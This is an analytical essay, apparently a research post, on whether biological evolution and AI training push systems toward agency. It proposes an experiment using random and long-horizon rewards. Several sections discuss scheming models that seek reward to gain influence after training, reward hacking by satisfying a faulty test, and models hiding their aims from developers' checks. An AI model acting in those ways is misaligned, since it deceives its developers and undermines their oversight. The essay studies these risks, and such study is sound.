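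The effect of removing selection also depends on the starting point. Joshi and colleagues let selection run for 45,000 generations, by which time their best maze agent had reached 91% of the maximum fitness, and then began choosing parents at random. Within 1,000 generations, the highest fitness had fallen to 0.03%. Complexity, which they measured as the information a network generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate separately, had reached as much as 1.57 bits under selection but fell to almost nothing without it. In Polyworld, complexity rose without selection, probably because the founders had almost none to lose, while the maze agents had finely tuned networks that random mutations soon broke.

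### Miconi's case for a passive trend

Miconi (2008), in *Evolution and Complexity*, argues that the maximum complexity of organisms has risen over the history of life because of a passive trend. Natural selection favors whatever works in an organism's circumstances, and there is no general reason for that to be something more complex. Even in an arms race between species, a simple opponent can often beat a complex one by exploiting a weak point.

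Miconi also points out that bacteria and other simple cells still outnumber everything else. Yaeger doubts that this counts against a drive, because simple and complex organisms mostly don't compete. Large animals provide new places for bacteria to live, so complexity could be rising steadily among animals while bacteria stayed as they were. But under McShea's definition, the bias in a fully driven trend must act throughout the range of complexity, so Yaeger's scenario would not qualify because its bias leaves out the simplest organisms.

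Miconi's examples of lineages that became simpler are harder to answer. Dust mites have lost their stomachs, and some cave fish have lost their eyes. The contagious tumor cells found in dogs and Tasmanian devils are single-celled parasites descended from mammals with complex bodies.

This conflicts with the Polyworld results less than it seems to. Yaeger and colleagues conclude that evolution is "entirely driven" at the scale of species, but they count selection for less complexity and selection for no change as driven. Miconi accepts that every lineage in a passive trend may be under strong selection, as long as the lineages have no shared direction. They differ about larger scales, where Yaeger suspects that life keeps creating richer niches, which would pull complexity upward overall. Yaeger calls this conjecture, and ten pairs of runs in one simple simulated world can't settle it.

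Miconi also argues that selection can either sustain a rise in complexity or prevent one. Selection preserves working designs, which can then lead to more complex ones that random search would almost never find. But if every small change to the current design makes it worse, selection keeps the population at that design. Complexity can keep rising only if the current designs can lead to successful ones that are at least as complex, and survive long enough to do so.

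The seven selected runs that stayed on their plateau are consistent with a trapped population. But a scrambled network can score well on the Polyworld measure without meeting Miconi's definition, which counts only parts that work together to produce some result. The higher complexity of the unselected runs therefore doesn't show that chance is better than selection at building working brains.

### When larger networks cost energy

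To simplify the analysis, Yaeger set up the Polyworld runs so that extra neurons used no extra energy. Yaeger and colleagues expected selection to reduce complexity wherever its disadvantages outweighed its benefits, but they did not test this.

In *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments*, Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2025) tested such a penalty on a different kind of agent. Their agents searched a grid for food and had to tell edible items from poisonous ones by color. The color code changed over one to four "seasons." The networks' wiring evolved over 400 generations, and each agent also used reinforcement learning during its lifetime. In half of the experiments, larger networks used more energy at every step.

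Without a penalty on size, networks grew in all four environments. The mutation settings may have contributed, since they often added neurons and never directly deleted them. Penalizing size led to smaller networks in every environment, with no significant difference in how well agents fed. With 20 runs per condition, the study could have missed a small loss in performance, but much of the extra size was probably unnecessary.

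Heesom-Green and colleagues also ran a control in which they assigned fitness at random, much as some researchers train language models on random rewards. They measured a network's structural complexity by how evenly it balanced separate modules against short paths across the whole network. Networks of a given size mostly fell within the same range, whether they had evolved to forage or evolved under random fitness. The researchers concluded that this complexity was mainly a by-product of size.

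Once network size was penalized, a more changeable world did not produce larger networks. Networks that evolved with four seasons were smaller than those that evolved with one or two, apparently because agents found less food and could not support as large a network. When Auerbach and Bongard rewarded simple bodies as well as distance traveled, many icy landscapes produced more complex bodies than flat ground did. But where the gaps in the ice were too large to cross, bodies became simpler than on flat ground, because the creatures could no longer improve their distance and selection acted mostly on simplicity.

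## What each reading predicts about AI training

Developers who train a language model with reinforcement learning decide what earns a reward, so they can switch selection off, as the Polyworld researchers did. To test agency this way, they would need AI counterparts for terms such as "ancestor" and "lower bound." The counterparts given below are inferences, as are the predictions and the experiment that follow from them.

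### Translating the biologists' terms

In AI training, a lineage is a series of models, each starting from the weights of the one before. The ancestor is the checkpoint at the start of a stretch of training, and the descendant is the checkpoint at the end. The Olmo 3 base model, for example, is the ancestor of three lines of training. As with fossils, ancestor-descendant pairs are comparable only if the amount of change within each pair is similar.

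A system at the lower bound has no agency, so its behavior never depends on the effects its actions would have. Text predictors probably start near this bound.

Selection is on when the reward depends on how well the model did, and off when a coin toss decides. Suppose every attempt at a task has the same chance *p* of earning a reward, whatever the model wrote. Under the SWE-Master formula, which compares each reward with the average of the others in its group, the expected advantage of any attempt is

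$$E[A_i] = p - p = 0$$

Some attempts still get lucky and become more probable, so the weights keep changing, but no kind of attempt has an edge on average.

Agency also needs its own measure, because if we judged it by scores on hard tasks, "more agentic" would mean little more than "more capable." Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Agentic In-Context Learning*, show one way to separate the two. They trained small models to guess a hidden target and let them first pay for evidence from various tools. Because they had set every probability in this artificial world, they could calculate both the best possible plan and the choices of a one-step rule, which values each tool as if the model had to answer right after using it. Before looking at any trained model, they searched for situations in which the plan and the rule lead to different choices. A model's choices in those situations show whether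 it more closely resembles the plan or the rule.

### Selection of planning and selection for planning

*Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober 2008) draws a distinction that helps to identify what is in dispute. There is selection *for* a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. There is selection *of* a trait if organisms that have it do better on average, for whatever reason. Sober's example is a toy that sorts marbles through round holes. All the round marbles are red and all the square ones are some other color, so only red marbles get through. The toy selects for roundness. There is selection of redness but not for it, because a round green marble would also have passed.

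Reinforcement learning selects for planning if planning causes higher rewards. Suppose one of a machine's four parts is faulty, and an agent may make two checks before naming it. A simple test shows which half of the remaining suspects contains the fault, so two tests always find it. The agent could instead use its first check to read the manual, which rules nothing out but allows the next test to identify the faulty part. Both routes take two checks and always succeed. An agent can follow the testing route by habitually choosing whichever check rules out the most suspects, but taking the manual route for its later benefit requires planning.

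With eight parts and still only two checks, simple tests leave two parts that could be faulty, and the agent has to guess between them. Using the manual still works every time. Rewarding the right answer now selects for planning, and few people would be surprised if planning became more common.

How much the reward counts later progress also matters. Suppose developers give each check one point for every time it halves the number of suspects, plus the points earned one step later multiplied by a discount γ between 0 and 1. On the eight-part machine, choosing a simple test first earns 1 + γ and choosing the manual first earns 3γ, so the manual earns more if γ is above 0.5. On the four-part machine, the totals are 1 + γ and 2γ, so the simple test earns more unless γ is 1, when the two tie.

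Wu and colleagues found this kind of switch in trained models. Models rewarded only for the final outcome made choices closest to the best plan, while those rewarded for immediate progress made choices closest to the one-step rule. The same difference appeared in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small pretrained language model. As the researchers raised the discount factor, extending credit further into the future, the models went from mostly matching the rule to mostly matching the plan between 0.5 and 0.7. Above about 0.95, agreement with the plan hardly changed, although a model that already follows the plan has little room to improve on this measure.

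Rewards for individual steps did not always produce short-sighted models. When Wu and colleagues adjusted the step rewards so that the best plan still received the highest total reward, the models again behaved like planners.

The disputed case is the four-part machine rewarded only for the right answer, because habit and planning then earn the same reward. Planning might still spread if it came with something useful, such as better tracking of earlier test results, which would reduce mistakes. Training would then select for accuracy, and planning would come along with it, like the color of the marbles. That could still produce a driven trend, but it could stop if new training tasks broke the link between planning and accuracy.

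*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives another reason to expect training to push systems toward agency. The essay treats training as strengthening patterns of computation according to the behavior they cause. A pattern that aims at reward in general and a patchwork of narrow habits can earn the same reward, but an unfamiliar task favors the general pattern because none of the habits covers it. A large and varied collection of tasks might therefore select for planning even if a habit could solve each one. However, the essay points out that developers may use so few kinds of reward that a patchwork is enough, and Eric Drexler argues that strong optimization for a narrow task can keep a system narrow.

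### Five observations

The readings differ in what they predict for five observations.

| Observation | Driven | Passive | Enough, then steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| The least agentic of equally capable models | Becomes more agentic over successive generations | Stays near the lower bound | Rises to the level the tasks require, then stays there |
| Change in models that start well above the lower bound | Most gain agency | Gains and losses are about equally common | Models below the required level gain, and those above it hold steady or lose |
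| Training with uninformative rewards | No general rise, if rewards cause the drive | Models near the bound rise about as much as with real rewards, and others show no shared direction | Agency drifts instead of settling at the required level |
| More training, or longer-horizon rewards | Both keep raising agency | The highest values climb as models spread out, but models away from the bound have no shared tendency to rise | More training on the same tasks stops helping, and longer horizons help only if they make more planning necessary |
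| Spread of agency among models with equal scores | Widens while the whole group moves up | Widens upward from the bound | Settles at a steady width |

Comparisons of the least agentic models have to hold capability fixed, because the minimum level of agency could rise just because developers stopped releasing weak models. Equally capable systems can differ in agency. For example, two software agents might each resolve 60% of a set of tasks, one by following a fixed routine and the other by choosing each step for its expected result. If agents that follow fixed routines keep appearing at every level of capability, the passive reading is favored, although a weak drive toward agency could also leave the minimum unchanged.

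The spread among models can identify the "enough, then steady" reading but is less useful for telling the other two apart. If each model takes independent random steps of typical size σ, the standard deviation of the group grows as σ√*t* over *t* steps, with or without a shared upward tendency. If something also pulls each model toward a preferred level with strength *a*, the standard deviation levels off at σ/√(2*a*). With steps of size 1 and a pull of 0.02, it levels off at 5, whereas without the pull it would reach 10 after 100 steps and 20 after 400.

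Training would pull models toward the required level of agency from both directions only if it penalized too much agency as well as too little. If extra planning carries no penalty, training might remove only the models that plan too little. The required level would then be a new lower bound, and models would spread out above it in a passive trend. A developer could create the downward pull by penalizing every extra step.

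A driven trend could also continue under uninformative rewards. Repeated body parts can become more different from one another under almost any change, and agency might likewise increase under almost any training update. If so, training would push systems toward agency, but the rewards would not be the cause.

### Coin-toss rewards in practice

Random rewards can greatly improve a language model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that they raised the score of one math model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points on a standard test, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the comparison for Qwen and Llama with similar results, and attributes the gain to contamination, meaning that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, that model could reconstruct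 54.6% of the test, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Other researchers suspect the gain comes from clipping, a limit on how much one update can change the probability of a response, which may favor responses the model already tends to give.

Contamination can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They compared two checkpoints of OLMo 2, one from the end of pre-training and one from soon afterward, when the model had begun training on a more carefully chosen mix of text. They then trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards. With one set of answers, the later checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9.

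The results also varied widely between runs. In a separate experiment, random rewards raised the later checkpoint's score by an average of 26.8 points, mostly because four of its eight runs ended at 59% or higher. Across twelve checkpoints from this later stage of training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that 26.8-point gain.

These experiments measured arithmetic, not agency, but anyone using random rewards as a control would face the same problems. A few runs from one checkpoint could support almost any conclusion, so the control needs many runs from every starting checkpoint, and the average matters more than the best run. Checkpoints with equal scores can also respond very differently to the same training. Mao and colleagues found two that each solved 3.5% of the problems, but after training with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other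 55%.

### An experiment to separate the readings

Researchers would start with eight small models from different developers and fine-tune two copies of each on records of solved problems. One copy would imitate a one-step rule, and the other a mixture of that rule and a full planner. The mixture would put the second copy near the middle of the agency scale, with room to move in either direction.

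Both copies should solve about half of the training tasks at the start. If they solved all of them, every attempt would earn the same reward and the updates would have no effect. Matching the two copies' scores would not be enough, so the researchers should also match how quickly the copies improve on some unrelated task.

The training tasks would be many versions of the four-part machine, some about faulty equipment and others about lost files or medical tests. Tool readings would sometimes be hard to interpret, so the models could improve without planning more. The habit and the plan would always use the same amount of resources and succeed equally often.

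Each copy would then train separately with three kinds of reward:

- **Short-horizon:** each check earns a reward for its immediate progress, with no credit for what it makes possible later.
- **Long-horizon:** only the right final answer earns a reward.
- **Random:** a coin toss decides, weighted to match the success rate of a paired long-horizon run at the same point in training.

All runs would have the same number of updates, similar amounts of text and the same limit on actions, because changing that limit would change more than how far ahead rewards count. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) trained web agents with limits of 5, 10 and 20 actions. Short limits gave the agents much less successful behavior to learn from, while the limit of 20 slowed learning at first because it was harder to tell which actions had helped.

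The researchers would measure agency without further training, on tasks the models were not trained on, such as scheduling, route finding and software repair. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains that different motivations can produce the same behavior in training and very different behavior afterward, so testing on training tasks is not enough. A preparatory step, such as reading the manual, would help later in half of the test situations and be useless in the other half. A model's agency score would be the share of useful preparations it makes minus the share of useless ones. A perfect planner would score 1 − 0 = 1, while a model that always prepares would score 1 − 1 = 0.

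This score also distinguishes planning from persistence. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) found that agents gave up too early after training on short records of work and carried on unnecessarily after training on very long ones, so longer attempts are not always more agentic. The researchers should also test several checkpoints during training, since a rise could reverse before training ends, as it did for instrumental behavior in one Olmo 3 lineage.

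With 25 runs for each combination of model, starting copy and reward, the experiment would need 1,200 runs, or 200 for each combination of starting copy and reward. That is just above the roughly 190 independent pairs needed to detect a 60/40 bias. But runs from the same model share an ancestor, so a stricter analysis would count each of the eight models as one result. All eight would move in the same direction by chance less than 1% of the time. Seven or more would do so about 7% of the time, so a seven-of-eight result would be weak evidence.

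The runs that start with the more agentic copies and use long-horizon rewards are the most informative, because these models are already above the lower bound on agency and the training tasks give them no direct reason to plan more.

The results would count against the driven reading if the more agentic copies fell in agency as often as they rose, or rose no more than the less agentic copies' distance from the bound would explain. A rise only in the less agentic copies would not change this, because the bound could produce it. There could still be a drive too weak for 200 runs to detect.

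It would count against the passive reading if the more agentic copies' scores rose in all eight models. A larger rise with long-horizon rewards than with random ones would point to selection as the cause. It would also count against this reading if both copies converged on the same intermediate score, because nothing in a passive trend would bring them together.

It would count against the "enough, then steady" reading if the more agentic copies kept gaining agency long after their scores on the training tasks had leveled off. The same is true if copies with equal scores kept diverging in agency even when training penalized extra steps.

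Suppose the two copies start with agency scores of 0.1 and 0.5. Final averages of 0.3 and 0.7 would suggest a drive, while 0.2 and 0.5 would fit a passive trend. If both ended at 0.25, training would have pulled them to a common level.

Short-horizon rewards should reduce planning, since steps like reading a manual bring no immediate reward. If planning increased anyway, the case for a general drive toward agency would be much stronger. If it decreased, that would show that the direction depends on the reward and that "training pushes toward agency" is too broad.

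The researchers should repeat the experiment with the eight-part machine, which requires planning. If the less agentic copies didn't learn to plan even there, the training or the test would be too weak to detect a push, and a flat result on the four-part machine would be uninformative. A version with only one kind of four-part problem would show whether variety matters, as the behavioral selection model suggests.

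### Where training differs from evolution

A mutation occurs whether or not it helps, but a gradient update changes the weights in a direction calculated to improve the score. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) still counts gradient descent as cumulative selection, though it acknowledges the objection that the gradient biases the variation. The difference can be small. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) shows mathematically that random mutations to a single network, without a population, can reproduce noisy gradient descent if there is a suitable rule for accepting or rejecting them.

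The difference matters more when selection is turned off. Polyworld's mutations didn't depend on what the agents did, but random rewards strengthen or weaken whatever the model happened to write, so its existing habits shape the changes. This may partly explain why the starting checkpoint mattered so much in Mao and colleagues' results, and it makes random rewards a less neutral control than random births and deaths.

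Trained models also pass on what they have learned. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares Darwinian evolution, in which inherited behavior is fixed, with Lamarckian evolution, in which offspring inherit what their parents learned. In its mathematical model, Darwinian adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the best behavior starts out rare, but the time Lamarckian adaptation takes doesn't depend on how rare that behavior was. An AI lineage might therefore go through its whole rise and plateau in a single training run.

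Lineages are also harder to separate in AI. Drawing on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, Boudry and Friederich argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In textbook cases of Darwinian evolution, organisms inherit from a few parents and change in small steps. AI developers borrow from competitors and sometimes redesign systems from scratch, which Boudry and Friederich say blurs lineages and weakens natural selection.

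SWE-Master shows how imitation across lineages would distort an ancestor-descendant count. It would be counted as one upward step in the Qwen lineage, even though most of the gain came from imitating two stronger models outside that lineage. If a hundred developers imitated the same two models, the count would include a hundred upward steps but provide little more evidence than one. Today's models may therefore include very few independent lineages, and the eight models in the proposed experiment would probably share some training text.

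Boudry and Friederich consider foresight the most important difference. Developers can choose which changes to try and which results to keep, and the second choice matters more. They compare AI training to domestication, in which breeders have produced both obedient dogs and fighting dogs. Selection alone therefore gives no reason to expect AI systems to be selfish or power-hungry.

That argument convincingly limits what we can predict from natural selection, but it doesn't show that agency will stay low. Breeders who want capable agents can select for agency. Boudry and Friederich leave aside the separate argument that power and self-preservation are useful for almost any goal.

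The effect of selection by many different people is less clear. Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that users and companies with different preferences are still breeders, and that their variety makes AI systems less likely to all become one type. In McShea's terms, strong selection in many directions could produce a passive trend. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had objected that people select AI for cognitive ability, which erodes the advantage that keeps humans in control. Boudry points to chess computers, which have become far stronger over decades without becoming harder to control. But chess programs are weak evidence about general agency, because they never have to plan for anything outside the game.

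In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry appeal to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no excuse for delaying measures against serious or irreversible harm. Their argument concerns how to act under uncertainty and does not establish which way selection pushes.

Developers also choose the tasks. If agency rose because developers replaced four-part machines with eight-part ones, an experiment with fixed tasks would not detect the rise.

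## Theoretical arguments about whether optimization favors agency

No one appears to have run that experiment, so the case for or against a drive toward agency rests largely on theory. Some arguments concern what a system needs to succeed, and others concern which successful systems training is likely to find. A proof that the best possible system is highly agentic wouldn't show that training pushes real systems toward agency, because training may stop at a much simpler system that scores almost as well.

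### Money pumps and coherence

Coherence arguments start from the observation that inconsistent preferences can make an agent lose money. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) uses the example of an agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces, and quinces to apples. Suppose it will pay one cent for any swap it prefers, and starts with an apple and a dollar. It pays to swap the apple for a quince, the quince for a pear, and the pear for an apple. Each round leaves it with an apple again and three cents less, so after 33 rounds it has an apple and one cent.

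An agent that maximizes expected utility can't fall into this trap. It gives every outcome a number, called a utility, and chooses the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Because its preferences follow the order of these numbers, they can't go around in a circle as the fruit preferences do. The traditional argument is that advanced AI systems will maximize expected utility, because otherwise they would keep losing things they value.

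But an agent can avoid such losses without maximizing expected utility. Suppose it prefers a fresh apple to a bruised one but can't rank either against a pear. It might swap the fresh apple for the pear, then the pear for the bruised apple, and end up worse off. It can prevent this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. No set of utilities fits its preferences, because if the pear were worth as much as the fresh apple, it would be worth more than the bruised one, and the agent doesn't rank it that way. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) doubts that optimization would eliminate every agent that doesn't maximize expected utility, and cites critiques by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales.

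The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah makes a different objection, that any behavior maximizes some utility function. If we assign a utility of 1 to the exact series of trades the fruit trader makes and 0 to every other series, its circular trading becomes optimal. The same method can make a robot's twitching on the floor optimal. We therefore can't conclude that a system is goal-directed just because it maximizes some utility function. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this argument as technically sound but contends that it misses a connection between coherence and goal-directedness.

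Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, agrees that coherence rules out no behavior but argues that it can still make some behavior more likely. The argument concerns the preferences a system actually has, not the ones an observer could invent for it.

In one of Grace's examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It pays $2 more for an upgrade that adds morning classes, then saves $1 by limiting the membership to evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and still can't attend the classes. If saving money is one of the program's goals, its preferences conflict, and resolving the conflict would change what it buys. Grace expects that such changes will usually make a system more goal-directed, because the system would waste less effort working against itself.

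The pressure to change could come from the system, its developers or competition with other systems. According to AI Impacts, a system would change itself only if it noticed an inconsistency in its preferences, stood to lose enough for the problem to matter, treated the loss as a reason to change, and could alter its preferences. Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and points out that humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

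Training can remove an inconsistency even if the system never detects it. *Agency and Coherence* quotes an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky in which an agent trades five apples for something on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. Training discourages this series of trades if losing an apple lowers the agent's reward, but not if the reward is unrelated to apples. The pressure toward consistency therefore comes from rewarding an outcome, as reinforcement learning often does, and not from the mathematics of coherence alone.

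Perfect coherence may also take more resources than it is worth. A comment on the essay compares a coherent agent that takes one unit of time per step with an agent that takes 0.99 units but acts incoherently on 1% of its steps. If each incoherent step is wasted and the agents race over 68 steps, the faster agent wins by 0.68 units when it wastes no steps and loses when it wastes any. Its chance of wasting none is 0.99<sup>68</sup>, or 50.5%, so it wins slightly more often than not. Its chance of winning first falls below half at 69 steps.

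Coherence arguments support a push toward agency only in systems that already have preferences. They can't explain how a text predictor with no preferences would first acquire any. The push should also fade once the remaining inconsistencies do less harm than removing them would, which is more consistent with agency rising to some adequate level than with it rising indefinitely.

### What a general agent must know

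*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to pursue a wide enough range of goals that take many steps must have learned how its environment works.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent receives a goal, such as "go to the kitchen, then start the dishwasher," and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal may also offer alternatives, such as either repairing a machine or fetching an engineer.

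The theorem covers agents that can handle every goal with up to *n* subgoals in sequence. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Let *P* be the true probability that some action leads from one state to another. Anyone who can observe the agent's choices under different goals can then calculate an estimate *P̂* that satisfies

$$|\hat{P}-P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

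If *P* is 0.5 and the agent does at least 90% as well as possible on goals with up to 100 subgoals, the estimate is within about 0.075 of the truth. At the same performance level on goals with up to 10,000 subgoals, the estimate is within 0.0075. Even an agent that does only 10% as well as possible on these longer goals would give an estimate within about 0.022.

In the proof, the agent chooses between bets. Suppose a button works 70% of the time, and a robot must press it ten times. Its goal is for the button to work either at most *r* times or more than *r* times, and its first action shows which it is aiming for. The robot can't influence the button, so its best choice is the more likely result. When *r* is 6, "more than 6" has a 65% chance. When *r* is 7, "at most 7" has a 62% chance. The best possible robot therefore switches to "at most *r*" when *r* reaches 7, so an observer can infer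 that the button's reliability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 presses, the range narrows to between 0.694 and 0.704. Imperfect agents may switch at slightly the wrong point, so the bound includes δ.

Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

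*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the environment or sometimes act at random. For random agents, the failure rate δ must be below one half. This is because a robot in the button example that chose between the bets by tossing a coin would succeed half the time, which is always at least half as often as the best robot, but its choices would reveal nothing about the button.

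Richens and colleagues also proved that agents that optimize only for the next step don't need a world model. If a red button is more likely to work than a blue one, an agent can do as well as possible by pressing red without estimating how reliable either button is.

An agent can have a world model without having a goal of its own, however, and in the theorem the goal always comes from outside. A weather simulation, for example, contains a detailed model of the atmosphere but has no goal. Richens and colleagues state that their proof doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan.

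The theorem applies to agents that are already competent at long goals, and doesn't show whether training will produce such agents. It does suggest how agency could become easier to develop. An accurate world model is enough, in principle, to work out a good plan for any well-defined objective. If a model gains much of that knowledge by learning to predict text, it might need little further training before it can plan. However, this would not by itself push training toward agency.

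### Why hard problems might reward persistence

In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training AI systems to solve hard problems pushes them toward agency. A system that had to cure a difficult disease would need to work around obstacles, decide what it needed to find out and design its own experiments. They allow that a simple drug may cure Alzheimer's, but they think a cure for aging would take a dogged and strategic system. They expect systems to become more driven as developers train them to solve harder problems, even if no one intends it.

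To see how the length of a task could matter, suppose a project has 20 stages and each attempt at a stage has a 90% chance of success, independent of earlier attempts.

| Attempts allowed at each stage | Chance of finishing 2 stages | Chance of finishing 20 stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 12% |
| 2 | 98% | 82% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 98% |

A second attempt adds 17 percentage points on the short project and 70 on the long one, so training on long projects should reward persistence much more. But a fourth attempt could add at most 2 points even on the long project, so the pressure toward persistence would fade unless developers moved to harder projects.

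A system can also be persistent without being agentic. One that followed a fixed rule of trying each stage three times would earn all the reward in this example without choosing any action for its expected effect. The argument works only if the obstacles are so varied that no fixed rule can deal with them. Diseases may well present such obstacles, but many training tasks may not.

Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to human evolution. People who wanted hot meals and sharper axes left more descendants than people who lazed around, although wanting an axe is not the same as wanting descendants. Training might likewise produce drives that raise an AI's score but are directed at something else. Humans later invented birth control, which shows how far such drives can depart from what selection rewarded. The analogy makes this outcome plausible, but it relies on one very unusual lineage. Miconi's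 examples of cave fish and dust mites show that selection also removes capacities whose burden outweighs their benefit.

A project can continue for years without any single AI model pursuing it from beginning to end. Eric Drexler's *The Resource Frame* (revised 2026) describes an arrangement in which some models propose plans, people choose among them, other models carry out limited tasks, and still others check the results. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves credit humanity's achievements to the tenacity of institutions as well as individuals. Their argument therefore supports a real push toward agency when one system has to do all of a hard and varied job, but a much weaker push when developers divide the job up.

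### From optimal systems to trained ones

Some researchers look for selection theorems, which are results about the kinds of agents that a broad class of environments will select for. Many of these theorems describe systems that no alternative can beat but don't model selection itself, so the reader has to assume that selection would find those systems. The world-model theorem is similar, since it starts from agents that already perform well.

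One such result shows that an agent can avoid needless losses without having a single goal. An agent with some memory of its past can act like a committee whose members have different utility functions, refusing any change that makes one member worse off. The agent that couldn't rank pears against apples could be a committee of two. One member likes pears more than either apple, the other likes pears less than either apple, and both prefer the fresh apple to the bruised one.

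Training may also stop long before it reaches an optimal system. Under the SWE-Master formula, a clumsy habit that always works gets no update, and neither does a perfect planner. A more useful theorem would concern broad solutions, meaning those that keep working after most small changes to the weights, because training should find them more easily and lose them less often. To support the claim that training pushes systems toward agency, the theorem would have to show that planners are broader solutions than habits.

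A counting argument is a prediction of what training will produce, based on how many solutions of each kind exist. These arguments usually concern whether a model will behave well in training only so that developers will deploy it. A vast number of long-term goals would give a model a reason to do this, while "follow instructions" is only one goal. If training selected at random from all the goals that earn full reward, the result would almost certainly be a long-term goal.

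Simplicity arguments assume instead that training favors goals that take less information to specify. Suppose there are 2<sup>20</sup> long-term goals, or about a million, and each takes 20 more bits to specify than "follow instructions" does. If every extra bit halves the chance that training finds a goal, the combined weight of the long-term goals is

$$2^{20} \times 2^{-20} = 1$$

This equals the weight of "follow instructions," so the odds are even instead of a million to one. Speed could shift the odds again, because a model with a hidden long-term goal has to work out that good behavior serves that goal, and training may favor models that skip this step.

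Ben Garfinkel, a critic of the classic arguments for AI risk, objects that counting possible agents in this way doesn't show which ones developers are likely to build. Experience with ordinary neural networks supports this objection. A rule chosen at random from all those that fit a set of training examples would almost always fail on new examples, yet trained networks often generalize well.

Counting and simplicity arguments also compare the goals of systems that already pursue goals. To address whether training favors agency, they would need to compare goal-directed systems with collections of habits, and the result would depend heavily on what counted as one habit. The arguments therefore give reason to take agentic solutions seriously as a possibility, but they don't establish that training pushes systems toward them.

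### Patterns that cause their own selection

The behavioral selection model of 2025, in which training strengthens patterns according to the behavior they cause, combines what training rewards with what it is likely to find in the first place. The essay that introduced the model doesn't give an equation for this, but a simplified one may help. Suppose two patterns compete to control a model's behavior, and one of them earns Δ*R* more reward than the other. After *t* updates, its odds of being in control are roughly

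$$\text{odds}_t = \text{odds}_0 \times e^{\eta t \Delta R}$$

where η measures how strongly each update responds to reward. Say a planning pattern starts with odds of 1 to 99 against a habit. If ηΔ*R* is 0.01, the odds become even after about 460 updates. If planning earns no extra reward, they stay at 1 to 99. And if the planning pattern never appears during training, its odds start at zero and remain there, no matter how much reward it would have earned.

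According to the essay, three kinds of motivation could earn the maximum reward:

- **Seeking reward:** the model aims at reward itself, or at something closely tied to it.
- **Scheming:** the model has a long-term goal and seeks reward so that it will have influence after training.
- **A patchwork:** the model has many narrow motives or habits that together produce the rewarded behavior.

Reward-seekers and schemers choose actions for their consequences, so both would be fairly agentic. A patchwork of narrower motives need not be agentic, and it might behave after training much as it did during training. Unfamiliar tasks favor general motives over a patchwork, so the push toward agency depends on how varied the training is.

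The model also explains why training might not produce the motives developers want. Suppose a coding system earns a point for each test its program passes, and one of ten tests is wrong. A system that cares only about writing correct code earns 9 points, while one that also satisfies the faulty test earns 10, so training favors the second. This push toward a higher score doesn't necessarily make the system more agentic, because a narrow habit of special-casing tests would earn the same extra point.

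Developers then select again when they inspect models and decide which to release. They may reject a model that openly pursues reward in ways that harm users, but their checks could favor one that hides its aims well. The order of events also matters, because a model that loses reward the first few times it tries a trick may never try it again, even if a subtler version would have earned reward. For these reasons, the essay treats reward as an important but not decisive influence on a model's motives.

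### Agency as something training must select for

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that agency consists of several abilities and tendencies that training has to develop, and that it doesn't simply emerge as systems become more intelligent. These include self-awareness, planning, judging actions by their consequences, and pursuing large-scale goals consistently. A system could be strong in some of these and weak in others.

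Ngo compares a language model to the human visual system, which does sophisticated work without pursuing goals of its own. He can imagine language models that answer questions no human can answer but have none of the traits on his list. He supports this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills humans find difficult are often easy for machines, and vice versa. Scientific reasoning might therefore be easier to build than desires, which our ancestors evolved long before they did science.

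Ngo also doubts that a goal learned in training must lead to extreme behavior. Someone who wants a coffee doesn't usually order ten to be more certain of getting one, because their goal is to get a coffee, not to maximize the probability of getting one. An AI system could likewise have goals that apply only in familiar circumstances.

But Ngo gives equally clear reasons to expect more agency. Systems that learn in complex environments will often do better if they think about the long-term effects of their actions, and competition with other systems should add to the pressure to do so. Developers will also have commercial reasons to prefer agents, because an agent can handle broad tasks that no one specifically trained it for. So Ngo claims that agency will rise if training selects for it, and otherwise may not.

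Developers have since partly met that condition. SWE-Master's training rewards a model for completing long software tasks rather than answering questions. Ngo's visual-system comparison fits early language models much better than today's software agents. The comparison is still a good reason to doubt that training a system to be more knowledgeable will, by itself, make it more agentic.

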